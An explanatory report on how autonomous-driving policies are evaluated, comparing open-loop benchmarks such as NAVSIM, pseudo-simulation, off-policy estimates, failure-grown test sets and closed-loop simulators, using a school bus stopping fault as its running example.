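The NAVSIM benchmark replaces distance from the human with an estimate of what would happen if the car followed its plan. The policy receives real sensor data once and plans a path for the next 4 seconds. A simple simulation moves the car along that path while everyone else moves as in the recording. The original version combines five subscores, each between 0 and 1:

PDM score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

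- **NC (no at-fault collision)** is 0 if the car causes a collision with a road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and otherwise 1.
- **DAC (drivable area compliance)** is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area.
- **EP (ego progress)** is the distance covered along the route, as a fraction of what a rule-based planner could cover safely.
- **TTC (time to collision)** is 0 if the car at any moment comes too close to a collision, assuming that it keeps its speed and direction.
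- **C (comfort)** depends on how sharply the car accelerates and brakes.

Because NC and DAC multiply the rest of the score, a crash with another car brings the score for the scene to 0. The score also separates policies that use sensors from those that don't much better than displacement error did on nuScenes. On the standard test scenes, a network that received only the car's motion and its navigation goal scored 65.6 out of 100, the best sensor-based policies in the comparison scored 84.0, and human drivers scored 94.8.

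Dauner and colleagues tested the score on 151 planners in nuPlan's simulator. For every type of planner, it tracked closed-loop results better than nuPlan's older, displacement-based score. The match was closer when the closed-loop runs lasted 4 seconds than when they lasted 15, and a wait at a school bus can easily last 40 seconds.

The formula could also give a higher score for driving past a loading school bus than for waiting. Dauner and colleagues acknowledge that it ignores rules such as stopping at stop signs and traffic lights, and it has no term for school buses. Suppose a car is stopped beside a loading bus, and the rule-based planner used to calculate EP would drive on. A policy that waits makes no progress, so its score is at most (0 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.58. A policy that drives past smoothly and hits nobody can score 1.

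In practice, the standard test set would exclude such a wait. To make the test harder, Dauner and colleagues removed scenes in which keeping the same speed and direction scored above 0.8. They also removed scenes in which the human driver scored below 0.8, since these often contained labeling errors. If the rule-based planner would drive past the bus, the waiting human scores no more than 0.58 and the second filter removes the scene. If the planner has to wait too, standing still scores high and the first filter removes it.

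### Eight methods on two benchmarks

Wang and colleagues collected published results for methods tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes in CARLA. Eight methods had complete results on both. The rank correlation between NAVSIM's PDM score and Bench2Drive's driving score was 0.90, which would be very unlikely if the two were unrelated.

The subscores had lower rank correlations, at 0.83 for progress, 0.71 for staying in the drivable area, 0.59 for time to collision and 0.45 for avoiding collisions. With eight methods, a rank correlation must reach about 0.74 to differ from zero at the 5% level, so the figure for avoiding collisions could easily be chance. All eight methods scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on avoiding collisions, which leaves little room to tell them apart. Removing one method, SafeDrive, raises the correlation for avoiding collisions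 to about 0.67.

SafeDrive had the best scores for collisions, drivable area and time to collision and the third-best PDM score, but it came only fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, which the closed-loop benchmark penalizes. But they also state that the scoring rules used for these results count slow driving separately and relax the time limit, so the penalty for slowness can hardly be the main reason, though an overly cautious car may lose points in other ways. Repeated closed-loop runs of the same model can also differ by about 5 points, enough to reverse some of the closer rankings.

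For displacement error, Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 with the driving score across seven methods. The ranks in their own data give a smaller figure:

| Method | Displacement error | Rank, smallest error first | Driving score | Rank, lowest score first | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 1.70 | 7 | 23.63 | 1 | 36 |
| UniAD | 0.73 | 1 | 37.72 | 2 | 1 |
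| VAD | 0.91 | 3 | 39.42 | 3 | 0 |
| ThinkTwice | 0.95 | 5 | 39.88 | 4 | 1 |
| DriveAdapter | 1.01 | 6 | 42.91 | 5 | 1 |
| Hydra-MDP | 0.82 | 2 | 52.80 | 6 | 16 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 0.92 | 4 | 65.89 | 7 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 64. Spearman's formula for n methods then gives

ρ = 1 − 6 · 64 / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 384/336 = −0.14

Neither −0.36 nor −0.14 differs reliably from zero, because a correlation across only seven methods would have to reach about 0.79 in either direction to do so. Removing one method, TCP, changes the correlation to +0.37, which would mean that methods with larger errors tended to drive better. Seven methods are too few to show that displacement error is useless for predicting closed-loop driving, but these results give no reason to trust it.

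### Comparing versions of one model

A maker with a fix to test usually compares two versions of the same policy, so studies within one model family are closer to its situation. The most encouraging one comes from Waymo. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained a series of models of one type with increasing amounts of computing power, then let them drive in a simulator. Some of the other road users there replayed recordings, and learned models controlled the rest. The number of failures η fell with computing power C along a curve of the form

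η = a · Cᵇ + K

where b is negative and K is a number of failures that more computing power does not remove. Open-loop error followed a similar curve, and the researchers concluded that it can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance. They point out that earlier, more pessimistic studies had compared different models.

The two curves fall together because more computing power improves both. A fix for one behavior typically doesn't change the model's size, only what it does in a few situations. The scaling result does not show that open-loop and closed-loop scores would also move together after such a fix.

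Guo and colleagues compared 20 saved versions of their own driving model, iPad, from the later part of training, when its performance had stabilized. They scored each version open-loop on recordings and closed-loop in Bench2Drive. The overall open-loop score and the progress score rose with closed-loop performance, but the open-loop scores for avoiding collisions and for time to collision were negatively correlated with it. The researchers suggest that this happened because other road users in the open-loop test followed their recorded paths and could not react to the car. The versions may also have been so similar that chance differences mattered. In either case, a maker who picked the version with the best open-loop collision score would tend to get one that performed worse in closed-loop driving.

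The same problem can affect a single module. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) combined different planners with several models that predict other road users' movements. More accurate predictions on recordings did not always lead to better driving, and some models with up to 86% fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) led to driving that was as good or better. Driving also depended on how consistent the predictions were from one moment to the next and how well they suited the planner. Waymo's school bus fault began with a change to this kind of software.

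### Why an average says little about one rare behavior

Suppose 1 scene in 1,000 involves a stopped school bus, and the driving model fails to stop in a tenth of those scenes before it is fixed. A test set of 12,000 scenes, about the size of NAVSIM's, would then contain 12 bus scenes and about one failure. Even if each failure lowered its scene's score from 100 to 0, removing the behavior completely would raise the average by only about 0.01 points. When Dauner and colleagues trained the same network three times from different random starting points, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.56 points, more than fifty times that improvement.

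The closed-loop average has the same weakness, because it hardly changes when the car no longer passes school buses. Even an open-loop score that predicted this average perfectly, with a correlation of 1, would be almost useless for detecting that loss. Closed-loop averages are not even closely correlated with each other. In Codevilla and colleagues' experiments, the share of the route that a network completed had a correlation of only 0.44 with the distance it drove between infractions.

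A good fix may also lower a car's overall score. Progress was the NAVSIM subscore that best predicted closed-loop results, but a car that has learned to wait for school buses makes less progress whenever it meets one. A maker that selects versions by overall score could therefore choose the unfixed one.

Scoring only school bus scenes keeps an average over all scenes from hiding failures on them, but a system that passes one of these scenes in open-loop testing can still fail it in closed-loop testing. Ul Haq and colleagues compared verdicts scene by scene and found that most open-loop passes became closed-loop failures.

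### Rejecting a fix and approving one

By their counts, networks had passed the open-loop test before 44 of the 46 closed-loop runs that went well (96%) and 150 of the 224 that went badly (67%). A network that will drive the scene safely is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely to pass as one that will not. An open-loop failure is far more informative, because it occurred before 33% of the bad runs and only 4% of the good ones, a ratio of nearly 8.

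If a tester gives a policy an even chance of handling a scene safely and these ratios apply, a pass on recorded data raises that chance to 59% and a failure lowers it to 12%. The exact figures are uncertain, because they come from three old steering networks and only two of the good runs had failed the open-loop test. But it makes sense that a failure changes the estimate more than a pass does, since a policy that makes serious errors even in familiar situations will probably make them on the road too, while one that avoids them in those situations may still fail through compounding error.

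This makes open-loop tests good for rejecting a fix and poor for approving one. In their 2026 survey, Guan and colleagues similarly call open-loop measures useful for fast iteration but weak as final evidence. Ul Haq and colleagues go further and conclude that offline results cannot reduce the amount of closed-loop testing needed, which seems slightly too strong. A tester who treated every open-loop failure as final could have skipped 76 of the 270 closed-loop runs, but would have reached two wrong verdicts. The other 194 runs would still have been needed.

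A bad open-loop score justifies rejecting a policy only when the error would matter if the car acted on it. A large displacement error may only mean that the policy chose a different safe path, and in the iPad experiment a worse collision score accompanied better driving. The 2.5-degree limit meets this standard because it corresponds to a meter of sideways drift. In the school bus case, such an error would be a plan to drive off while the recording shows the stop arm out and no signal from the bus driver to proceed. If a supposedly fixed policy produces that plan, engineers have good reason to reject it before running a simulation.

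## Can a static test set cover what a rollout would reach?

A static test set misses many recurrences of a behavior because nobody recorded the views from the places a policy drifts to. Without running a full simulation, testers can create some of those views in advance, estimate statistically from old recordings how a new policy would behave, or collect the missing states from the policy's own failures.

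### Rendering nearby views in advance

Cao and colleagues' method, *pseudo-simulation*, is the basis of the NAVSIM v2 benchmark and tests a policy in two stages.

In Stage 1, the policy receives one real recorded observation and plans a path for the next 4 seconds. A simple simulation moves the car along this path. Other cars react to the policy's car by a fixed rule, which they did not do in the original NAVSIM. Pedestrians move as they did in the recording. The result is a score, s₁, and the car's endpoint, x̂.

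In Stage 2, the policy sees the scene as it would look 4 seconds later from several points near the human driver's position at that time. The points are 0.5 meters apart sideways, up to 2 meters on either side of the human's position. Along the road they are 5 meters apart, from the shortest distance in which the car could have stopped to the longest it could have covered. From each point, the policy plans another 4 seconds and receives another score. No camera was at those points, so the researchers build a 3D model of each scene from the recorded images and render the new views from it. They use a form of Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft-edged colored blobs. Building the model takes one to two hours per scene, but they do it only once, before testing any policy.

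Points close to x̂ count most. If xᵢ is one of the points and sᵢ is the policy's score there, then

wᵢ = exp(−‖xᵢ − x̂‖² / 2σ²)

s₂ = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

final score = s₁ · s₂

Cao and colleagues set σ² to 0.1. If the distances are in meters and the first path ends exactly at one of the points, that point gets 63% of the weight. Its neighbors half a meter to either side get 18% each, and the rest together get less than 1%. The score therefore depends mainly on views close to those the policy would have met.

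To check pseudo-simulation, the researchers scored 83 planners on 244 real and 4,164 synthetic observations, then let the same planners drive for 8 seconds in nuPlan's simulator. The pseudo-simulation scores accounted for about 80% of the variation in the closed-loop scores (R² = 0.8), against 70% for the best single-stage test. The researchers count 13 planner runs per scene for pseudo-simulation and 80 for an 8-second rollout, though the numbers of observations in this experiment imply about 18 for pseudo-simulation.

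The displaced views expose many failures. On NAVSIM v2's public test set, an established camera-based policy called LTF scored 96.2 for avoiding collisions from the recorded views and 77.7 from the rendered, displaced ones. Poor image quality explains little of this drop. Rendering the scenes from the original viewpoints lowered LTF's overall planning score only from 62.3 to 61.0, but moving the viewpoints lowered it to 44.2.

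The R² of 0.8 between pseudo-simulation and closed-loop driving supports the two-stage design but not the rendering, because all 83 planners received the exact positions of nearby objects instead of camera images. The closed-loop driving also took place in a simulator, and Cao and colleagues do not claim that pseudo-simulation predicts performance on real roads.

### A school bus in pseudo-simulation

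The two stages cover 8 seconds. If a car stops for a school bus and drives away after 12 seconds, a scene that begins when the car stops will miss the recurrence. A tester can start more scenes later in the wait, but each one puts the car back near where the human driver was, which erases any drift the policy had built up.

The grid of viewpoints is also coarse along the road, the direction that matters most here. Its steps are 5 meters, but a recurrence can begin with a car that stops half a meter too far forward. The researchers pair each view with a short history of the car's motion taken from real human driving, and they discard any history in which the speed differs from the recorded driver's by more than 1 meter per second. If the recorded driver was stopped, no rendered view shows the scene from a car that is already passing the bus at speed.

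The final score does not show when a policy leaves the area that the viewpoints cover, because the formula divides the weights by their sum, so they always add up to 1. If a path ends 3 meters to the side, a meter beyond the last viewpoint, that viewpoint gets 99.8% of the weight, and the score describes how the policy behaves in a place where it would not be. A tester can detect this by checking the sum of the weights before the division. That sum is about 0.007 in this case, compared with 1.6 for a path that ends on a viewpoint.

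A filter in NAVSIM v2 could completely hide the target behavior. If the human driver broke a rule in the recording, the policy loses no points for breaking the same rule in that scene. Cao and colleagues added the filter to allow for labeling errors and sensible exceptions, such as briefly using the opposite lane to get around an obstacle, but they acknowledge that it may overlook important failures. If a tester added a rule about school buses to the score, the filter would cancel the penalty for illegally passing a bus in every scene where the human driver had done the same, as three drivers did in Austin. A tester who wants evidence about one behavior should switch the filter off for that rule and review by hand the scenes in which the human broke it.

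### Estimating a new policy's behavior from old recordings

A maker usually has far more recordings of the unfixed version than of the fixed one. *Off-policy evaluation* uses recordings of one policy to estimate how another would perform. Its simplest form, *importance weighting*, gives more weight to recorded runs that the new policy would have been more likely than the old one to produce.

Let π₀ be the policy that made the recordings and π the fixed policy. Let π(a|s) be the probability that π takes action a in situation s, and let vᵢ equal 1 if run i shows the target behavior and 0 if it does not. From n runs, the estimated rate of recurrence is

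(1/n) Σ wᵢvᵢ, where wᵢ is the product of π(a|s) / π₀(a|s) over all steps of run i

Jiang and Xie (2025) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that this estimate is correct on average as long as π₀ has some chance of taking every action that π might take.

In an invented example with a single decision, the unfixed policy met 1,000 stopped school buses and either held its position or crept forward each time. The fixed policy holds 90% of the time and creeps forward 10% of the time.

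| Action | Recorded runs | Illegal passes | Weight | Weighted passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 600 | 6 | 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 | 9 |
| Creep | 400 | 200 | 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 | 50 |

The weighted passes add up to 59, so the estimate is 5.9%, down from 20.6% for the unfixed version. This estimate is correct, and it didn't require running the fixed policy.

Now suppose the fixed policy never creeps. In the remaining 10% of encounters it asks a remote assistant what to do, which the unfixed version never did, and half of these requests end in an illegal pass. The true rate is again 5.9%, but the recordings contain no such requests, so the estimate counts only the 6 passes after holding and comes to 0.9%. More recordings would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. In *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) prove that for one-step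 decisions the estimate falls short by exactly the expected contribution of the actions the recordings cannot contain.

The problem is visible in the weights, which should average 1 but here average 0.9, because the recordings contain no evidence about a tenth of the fixed policy's decisions. A cautious tester can count every such decision as a recurrence and report a rate of at most 10.9%. That bound is valid, but too loose to support a claim that the behavior is rare.

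Long waits cause a second difficulty, because the weights multiply at every step. Suppose that in each second of a 40-second wait the unfixed version stays put with probability 0.9, while the fixed policy always stays. Only 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%, of the recorded runs last the whole wait, and each of them has a weight of about 68. About 15 of 1,000 recordings therefore determine the entire estimate, and a single illegal pass among them would raise it by almost 7 percentage points. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes several ways to make such estimates more stable, but reports that they often remain too variable to be useful.

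More randomness in the original policy would help a static test set cover what a rollout would reach. Jiang and Xie note that engineers often add randomness to systems that make one-step choices so that the logs will be useful later. But engineers can't responsibly let a car act at random beside a school bus.

*RoboFQE* (Deng, Shin and colleagues, 2026) avoids multiplying weights by training a network to predict, from an observation and an action, how well the rest of a run will go. The network's prediction at each recorded step has to agree with its prediction for the next step, assuming the tested policy chooses the next action. The outcomes at the ends of the recorded runs therefore gradually inform the predictions at their beginnings.

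On four sets of simulated robot-arm tasks, the estimates were off by 2% to 6% when the recordings included runs by half-trained policies. With only human demonstrations, which nearly always succeed, the error rose to between 19% and 31%. The researchers also tested a policy that acted at random and never succeeded. The method rated it about as highly as the trained policies, or higher, because the recordings contained nothing like its actions.

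Deng and colleagues therefore recommend the method only for policies that behave much like the recorded ones, such as successive versions from one training process. A repaired policy meets that condition for most of a drive, but not beside a school bus, where its makers have deliberately changed its behavior.

Measuring a rare behavior also requires accurate labels. On a real robot arm, the estimates were off by only 7.5%, even though the program that judged whether each run had succeeded was right just 83% of the time. The policies tested there succeeded in 33% to 81% of their runs. But if a behavior occurs in 1 run in 100, a detector with 83% accuracy could raise about 17 false alarms for each real case.

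### Test sets grown from failures

The most direct way to obtain the missing states is to run the fixed policy, in simulation or on the road. Whenever the target behavior recurs, engineers save the sensor data from several seconds before the failure, note what the car should have done and add the case to the test set. This is similar to DAgger, except that some of the new states go into the test set instead of the training data. Engineers need to keep the test and training sets apart, since a policy that passes a case it trained on may have memorized it.

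In their survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) find that developers mostly use such failures as a fixed dataset for a single round of training. They call for developers to keep refining the policy and retesting each version on the same kinds of hard cases. Developers can also add failures from other cars to the collection. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) describes how to turn crash records into simulated scenes, including scenes with kinds of failure that hand-designed tests miss.

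One failure can also yield several test cases, but only if the variants preserve its cause. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a failure in a simulator and uses a language model to describe what led to it. The model then proposes changes to the weather, the route or the other road users that should leave this cause in place. In one case, the car had collided with a road user in its path, but when the language model received only the label "collision", it produced a scene in which the car ran a red light instead.

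The share of variants that clearly preserved the cause was 6.7 percentage points higher with the description of the cause than with plain prompting, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.104). The gain was 10.6 points when borderline cases were included (p = 0.011). These variants are scenes for a simulator, so only their starting conditions are static, and the policy's actions determine what happens next.

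### How a test set ages and wears out

A test set built from failures tests for the problems of the version that failed. Suppose the first version of a fix fails because the car stops too far forward, and engineers save 200 such cases. The second version stops in the right place and passes all 200, but it edges forward when another car pulls up close behind, which the set doesn't test. Testers can measure how outdated a set is by running the current version in simulation and counting how many of the situations it reaches are unlike any in the set.

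Stored data can also become outdated. *Scenario-Based Test Reduction and Prioritization for Multi-Module Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) explains that a driving recording contains both raw sensor data and the outputs of the car's software modules. Engineers can therefore replay stored inputs through one updated module without running the others. This saves time, but those inputs still reflect the upstream software as it was on the day of the recording. A test that fed the planner stored predictions from before Waymo's August 2025 update would probably have missed the school bus fault, which came from the new predictions.

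Repeated tuning against a test set makes its scores less reliable, even if the policy's state distribution stays the same. Each time engineers keep a change because it raised the score, they adapt the policy a little more to those particular cases, and the best-scoring of many equally good candidates will look better than it is. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) warns that reusing held-out data this way can easily lead to overfitting, and offers an algorithm that permits many such checks while provably avoiding it.

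At least one score on the NAVSIM v2 benchmark is not fully independent of the data that guided development. *Driving on Registers* (2026) presents DrivoR, a camera-based policy that came close to the top of a March 2026 comparison on the benchmark's hardest test set. DrivoR's developers used a validation set that overlaps with this test set, a choice the benchmark's organizers had approved.

A scoring formula can lose its value in a similar way. Yang and colleagues report that some developers use NAVSIM scores as rewards in training. This training can raise the score without improving behavior that the formula does not measure. Published scores are now so close together that small differences are hard to distinguish from chance.

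A maker can keep a test set useful for longer by hiding some cases from its engineers until just before a release. Once the engineers have seen the results and acted on them, those cases become ordinary tests, and the maker needs new hidden cases from the latest version's rollouts.

### Catching an old failure in a new release

Static sets are well suited to *regression testing*, rerunning old tests after a software change to see whether anything has broken. In conventional software, engineers can often rerun only the tests for the parts they changed. *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that this shortcut assumes changes have local effects, which is not true of autonomous systems. Testing every release on every known failure is therefore safer, and static tests are fast enough for this because the cases are independent and can run on many computers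 at once.

Engineers can also give the old and new releases identical inputs, so they can attribute a difference in outputs to the software rather than to a different bus, street or driver. This is harder in closed-loop runs, because two versions that act differently soon face different scenes.

For the school bus, a good regression set would contain the raw sensor data from every known illegal pass, starting several seconds before the car moved off. Engineers would run these data through the complete software, including prediction. If a new release plans to drive on in any of these cases while the stop arm is still out, the engineers can hold it back before any car uses it.

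## How does closed-loop simulation work, and how far does it match reality?

A closed-loop simulator divides time into short steps, or *ticks*, and repeats the same operations at each one. *Lao Siji* (2026), which describes a driving policy entered in a simulation contest, gives the contest's rate as ten ticks per second. At that rate, a 40-second wait at a school bus takes 400 ticks. One tick of the bus scene goes like this:

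1. The simulator places virtual cameras at the car's current position and generates the images they would record there.
2. The policy receives these images and outputs an action, such as a short path to follow.
3. A vehicle model moves the car. In the simplest version, a car with position x, speed v and acceleration a has position x + vΔt and speed v + aΔt after a tick of Δt seconds.
4. The simulator moves the bus, the other cars and any pedestrians.
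5. A checking program looks for the target behavior. It keeps a record of whether the car has begun to yield and whether anything has released it since. If the car drives on without a release, the program records a recurrence.

If the policy accelerates the car from a standstill at 0.5 meters per second squared for one second, or ten ticks, the car moves forward about 22 centimeters, and the next image shows the bus from that position.

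AlpaSim, the open-source simulator used in the contest, runs image generation, the policy and the physics as separate programs that exchange messages, according to *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026). Testers can therefore replace one part and keep the others, but each part can differ from reality in its own way.

### How the other road users move

The simplest method is *log replay*, in which every road user except the tested car repeats its recorded movements. The contest on AlpaSim used it. The movements are real, but they don't change in response to the tested car. If the recorded driver left after 12 seconds and the tested car correctly keeps waiting, the car behind may drive into it.

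The collision figures in *NVIDIA OmniDreams* may partly reflect this problem. When NVIDIA ran its Alpamayo 1.5 policy on 574 reconstructed scenes, the car collided with something in 6.9% of runs, including rear collisions in 5.3%. Cars behind the tested car would produce this pattern if they could not brake for it, though NVIDIA does not give the cause.

*Reactive agents* respond to the tested car. The simplest follow a written rule, such as keeping a set distance from the vehicle ahead, so they stop behind a waiting car. But they do only what the rule allows, so if every simulated driver obeys the law, the simulation leaves out cars that illegally pass the bus, like the three in Austin.

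### How the simulator produces sensor data

CARLA, the simulator behind the Bench2Drive benchmark, uses a video game engine. Designers build the roads, vehicles and weather, so testers can control every detail and know exactly when a stop arm is out, but the images and the car's handling are simplified. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a CARLA benchmark, pairs each altered route with an ordinary one at the same place and with the same traffic, which isolates the effect of the alteration. It does not claim that its results transfer directly to real roads.

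Other simulators reconstruct scenes from real drives. AlpaSim usually works this way, and *OpenLongTail* (2026) describes how AlpaSim renders new camera images from the car's simulated position at every step. AlpaSim uses a separate model of the ground and lanes to check whether the car has collided or left the road. The images can be very realistic near the recorded route. *RealEngine* (2025) compared plans that driving policies made from real and simulated sensor data in the same scenes, and the plans' scores differed by only about 1%. But the comparison was open-loop, so it could not show how the policies would drive on simulated images after leaving the recorded path.

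Farther from that path, reconstructed images can blur, lose objects or show things that were never there. Moving parts are also difficult to reconstruct, and NVIDIA gives walking pedestrians and windshield wipers as examples. A stop arm swinging out from a bus could be difficult too.

The newest simulators use *world models*, networks trained on video to generate what the cameras would record next. NVIDIA's OmniDreams starts from one image and a written description of conditions such as the weather. It then generates new frames from its earlier frames and a simple drawing of the scene, which shows lane lines, signs and a box for each road user. It can produce storms or a mattress on a car roof without a recording of such a scene.

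The drawing represents a bus as a box and has no listed element for a stop arm. The arm may therefore exist only in the generated images, and it could disappear from them without changing the simulator's record of the scene. The checking program would then have to infer from the images whether the arm was out.

OmniDreams also generates frames in groups. With four cameras, each group has 16 frames, or about half a second of video at 30 frames per second. AlpaSim fixes the paths of the car and the other road users for that half second. At 5 mph, a car travels about 1.2 meters before new images can affect how it drives.

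Waymo (2026) announced its own world model in February 2026. It is based on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general world model, and generates camera images and laser range readings. Engineers can change a scene by altering the car's driving, rearranging the road and its users, or describing the change in words. Waymo suggests using the model to check whether a car could safely have driven more confidently instead of yielding, a judgment its cars got wrong at school buses. The company says the model stays realistic farther from the recorded route than reconstructed scenes do, but that image quality is harder to keep stable in longer simulations. The announcement includes simulated encounters with a tornado and an elephant, but no figures on how often simulated and real outcomes agree.

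A simulator needs one method for moving road users and one for producing sensor data:

| Method | What it may get wrong | Possible effect at a school bus |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay | Other people's reactions | A following car hits the tested car because it keeps waiting |
| Rule-based reactive agents | Rude, illegal or unusual behavior | Nobody honks or pulls around the waiting car |
| Game engine | Appearance and vehicle physics | The stop arm is easier to see than a dirty one in low sun |
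| Reconstructed scene | Appearance away from the recorded route, and moving parts | The arm blurs as the car moves alongside |
| Learned world model | Consistency of objects, and the timing of reactions | The arm disappears while the bus is still loading |

Delays can cause errors with any of these methods. A simulator can stop its clock while the policy computes an action, but real traffic keeps moving.

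Remote human assistants are easy to leave out of a simulation. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, divides a driving test into six components: the scenario, other road users, perception, localization, vehicle movement, and the computer that runs the driving software. Remote assistance is not one of them. A simulator with no assistant, or with one who always answers correctly, cannot reproduce the wrong answer from Michigan that preceded the Austin violation. Testers could add a simulated assistant with realistic delays and errors, but they would need records of real requests to set the rates.

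### Paired trials

The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between how a policy behaves in simulation and in the real world. To measure it, testers run the same policy in a real scene and in a simulated copy, then compare the results. If the policy passes in simulation but fails in reality, the result is *false confidence*, and the opposite is a *false alarm*. Lambertenghi, Weissl and their co-authors ask researchers to publish the full table of agreements and disagreements. Only 8 of the 235 studies they reviewed reported pass/fail or disengagement rates.

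Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran such a comparison with a small self-driving car on indoor tracks. They tested a modular system that used laser range data and an end-to-end network that used camera images. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane. The researchers also tried *mixed reality*, in which the real car drives on the track while a computer adds virtual objects to its sensor data.

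| System and course | Real failures | Simulated failures | Mixed-reality failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, obstacle on a turn | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| End-to-end, obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, obstacle on a turn | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
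| End-to-end, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The overall failure rates were fairly close, at 7 of 29 real runs and 5 of 29 simulated ones, but no course produced a failure in both. A maker who compared only the totals would have greatly overestimated the simulator's accuracy.

To find the cause of the modular system's failures, the researchers gave it the exact positions of the obstacles. It then passed all 8 runs both in reality and in simulation, so the problem was how it perceived the obstacles. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one. With the same commands, its average turning radius was about 0.98 meters in both directions, while the real car's was 1.79 meters to the left and 1.14 to the right. This large physical error does not explain why the modular system's failures did not appear in simulation.

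Mixed reality matched the real failure counts on every course, but each course had only three to eight runs. A maker could use the same method to put a virtual school bus in front of a real car on an empty lot. The bus would still be simulated, so its appearance could be wrong.

The correlation between simulated and real results can depend heavily on which scenes testers choose. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) had a robot arm pick up objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and ran simulated copies of the trials. For one policy, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.59 when the objects started from any of four positions. It fell to about −0.05 when the researchers left out one position that was difficult both in simulation and in reality. The simulator had reproduced the difference between the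 hard position and the other three, but it did not predict results among those three.

Even with a good simulator, some paired simulated and real trials will end differently, because a slightly different object position or a random choice by the policy can change the result. To reduce this noise, Badithela and colleagues used the same random seeds in simulation and reality and averaged 20 simulated runs for each real starting position, moving the object slightly each time. They also used the pairs to combine simulated and real trials statistically.

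The simulated lighting was adjusted until the policy succeeded as often as possible in simulation. This makes sense if the real policy usually succeeds and poor simulated lighting causes false alarms. But a tester looking for recurrences of a behavior could unknowingly use the same procedure to remove the conditions that trigger it.

### Ranking robot policies in a video model

Makers often use simulation to decide which of several policies is best. For that purpose, the simulator can get every success rate wrong as long as it puts the policies in the right order. The *mean maximum rank violation*, or MMRV, measures how badly it gets the order wrong. Let Rᵢ be the real success rate of policy i and Pᵢ its success rate in simulation. For two policies i and j,

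violation(i, j) = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the statements Pᵢ < Pⱼ and Rᵢ < Rⱼ are not both true or both false, and otherwise 0

MMRV = (1/n) Σ maxⱼ violation(i, j), summed over all n policies

Suppose three policies have real success rates of 80%, 60% and 55%, and simulated rates of 50%, 20% and 30%. The simulator ranks the second and third in the wrong order, and their real rates differ by 0.05. The largest violations for the three policies are therefore 0, 0.05 and 0.05, so the MMRV is 0.10/3, or about 0.03, where zero is a perfect score. Reversing a good policy and a bad one raises the MMRV much more than reversing two of nearly equal quality.

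*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Google DeepMind, December 2025) tested eight versions of a *vision-language-action model*, a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The policies controlled a two-armed robot in five tasks, such as putting grapes into a compartment of a gray box. The simulator was Veo 2, a video generator that the researchers trained further on robot recordings. It took a starting image and a series of planned arm positions and generated matching views from the robot's four cameras. The policy used these images to choose its next movements.

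The researchers compared simulated and real results on 80 pairs of a scene and an instruction. Including later experiments, they ran more than 1,600 real trials. People watched each eight-second simulated episode and marked it a success or failure. The simulator ranked the eight policies well, and its success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones but were lower.

In another experiment, the researchers changed scenes by adding a colored cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up. For the policy that had performed best in ordinary scenes, the simulator ranked these changes by difficulty with an MMRV of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.86. That correlation is quite uncertain because it is based on only four kinds of change. The policies were hard to tell apart on unfamiliar objects because they all did poorly. The researchers also used the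 simulator to look for unsafe behavior.

A simulator that underestimates success can still miss the target behavior in a safety test, because unrelated failures may end the rollout before that behavior occurs. Veo still had trouble simulating contact between the gripper and small objects, and in one episode an object appeared from nowhere. If a simulated robot drops a cup after three seconds, the test won't show that the real robot would have put the cup on a hot stove.

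### Different results from identical runs

Some simulators give different results when testers run the same policy in the same scene twice. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found that in repeated CARLA runs, positions could deviate from their average by up to 59 centimeters. The deviation stayed within 1 centimeter only when the computer ran at 75% of its capacity or less and the run ended at the first vehicle collision.

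*Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) found that about a third of driving scenarios in CARLA could give inconsistent results, according to a summary in *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026). According to *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026), possible causes of such variation in robot simulation include rounding in calculations, the order in which a computer handles events, and delays between programs.

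A 59-centimeter deviation is larger than the half-meter error that started the car's drift in the earlier school bus example. If the unfixed version drives on in one run and the fixed version waits in another, the simulator may have caused the difference. Testers therefore need to repeat each scene and compare rates. If the behavior appears in a fifth of a scene's runs, a single run misses it 80% of the time, and ten independent runs all miss it about 11% of the time.

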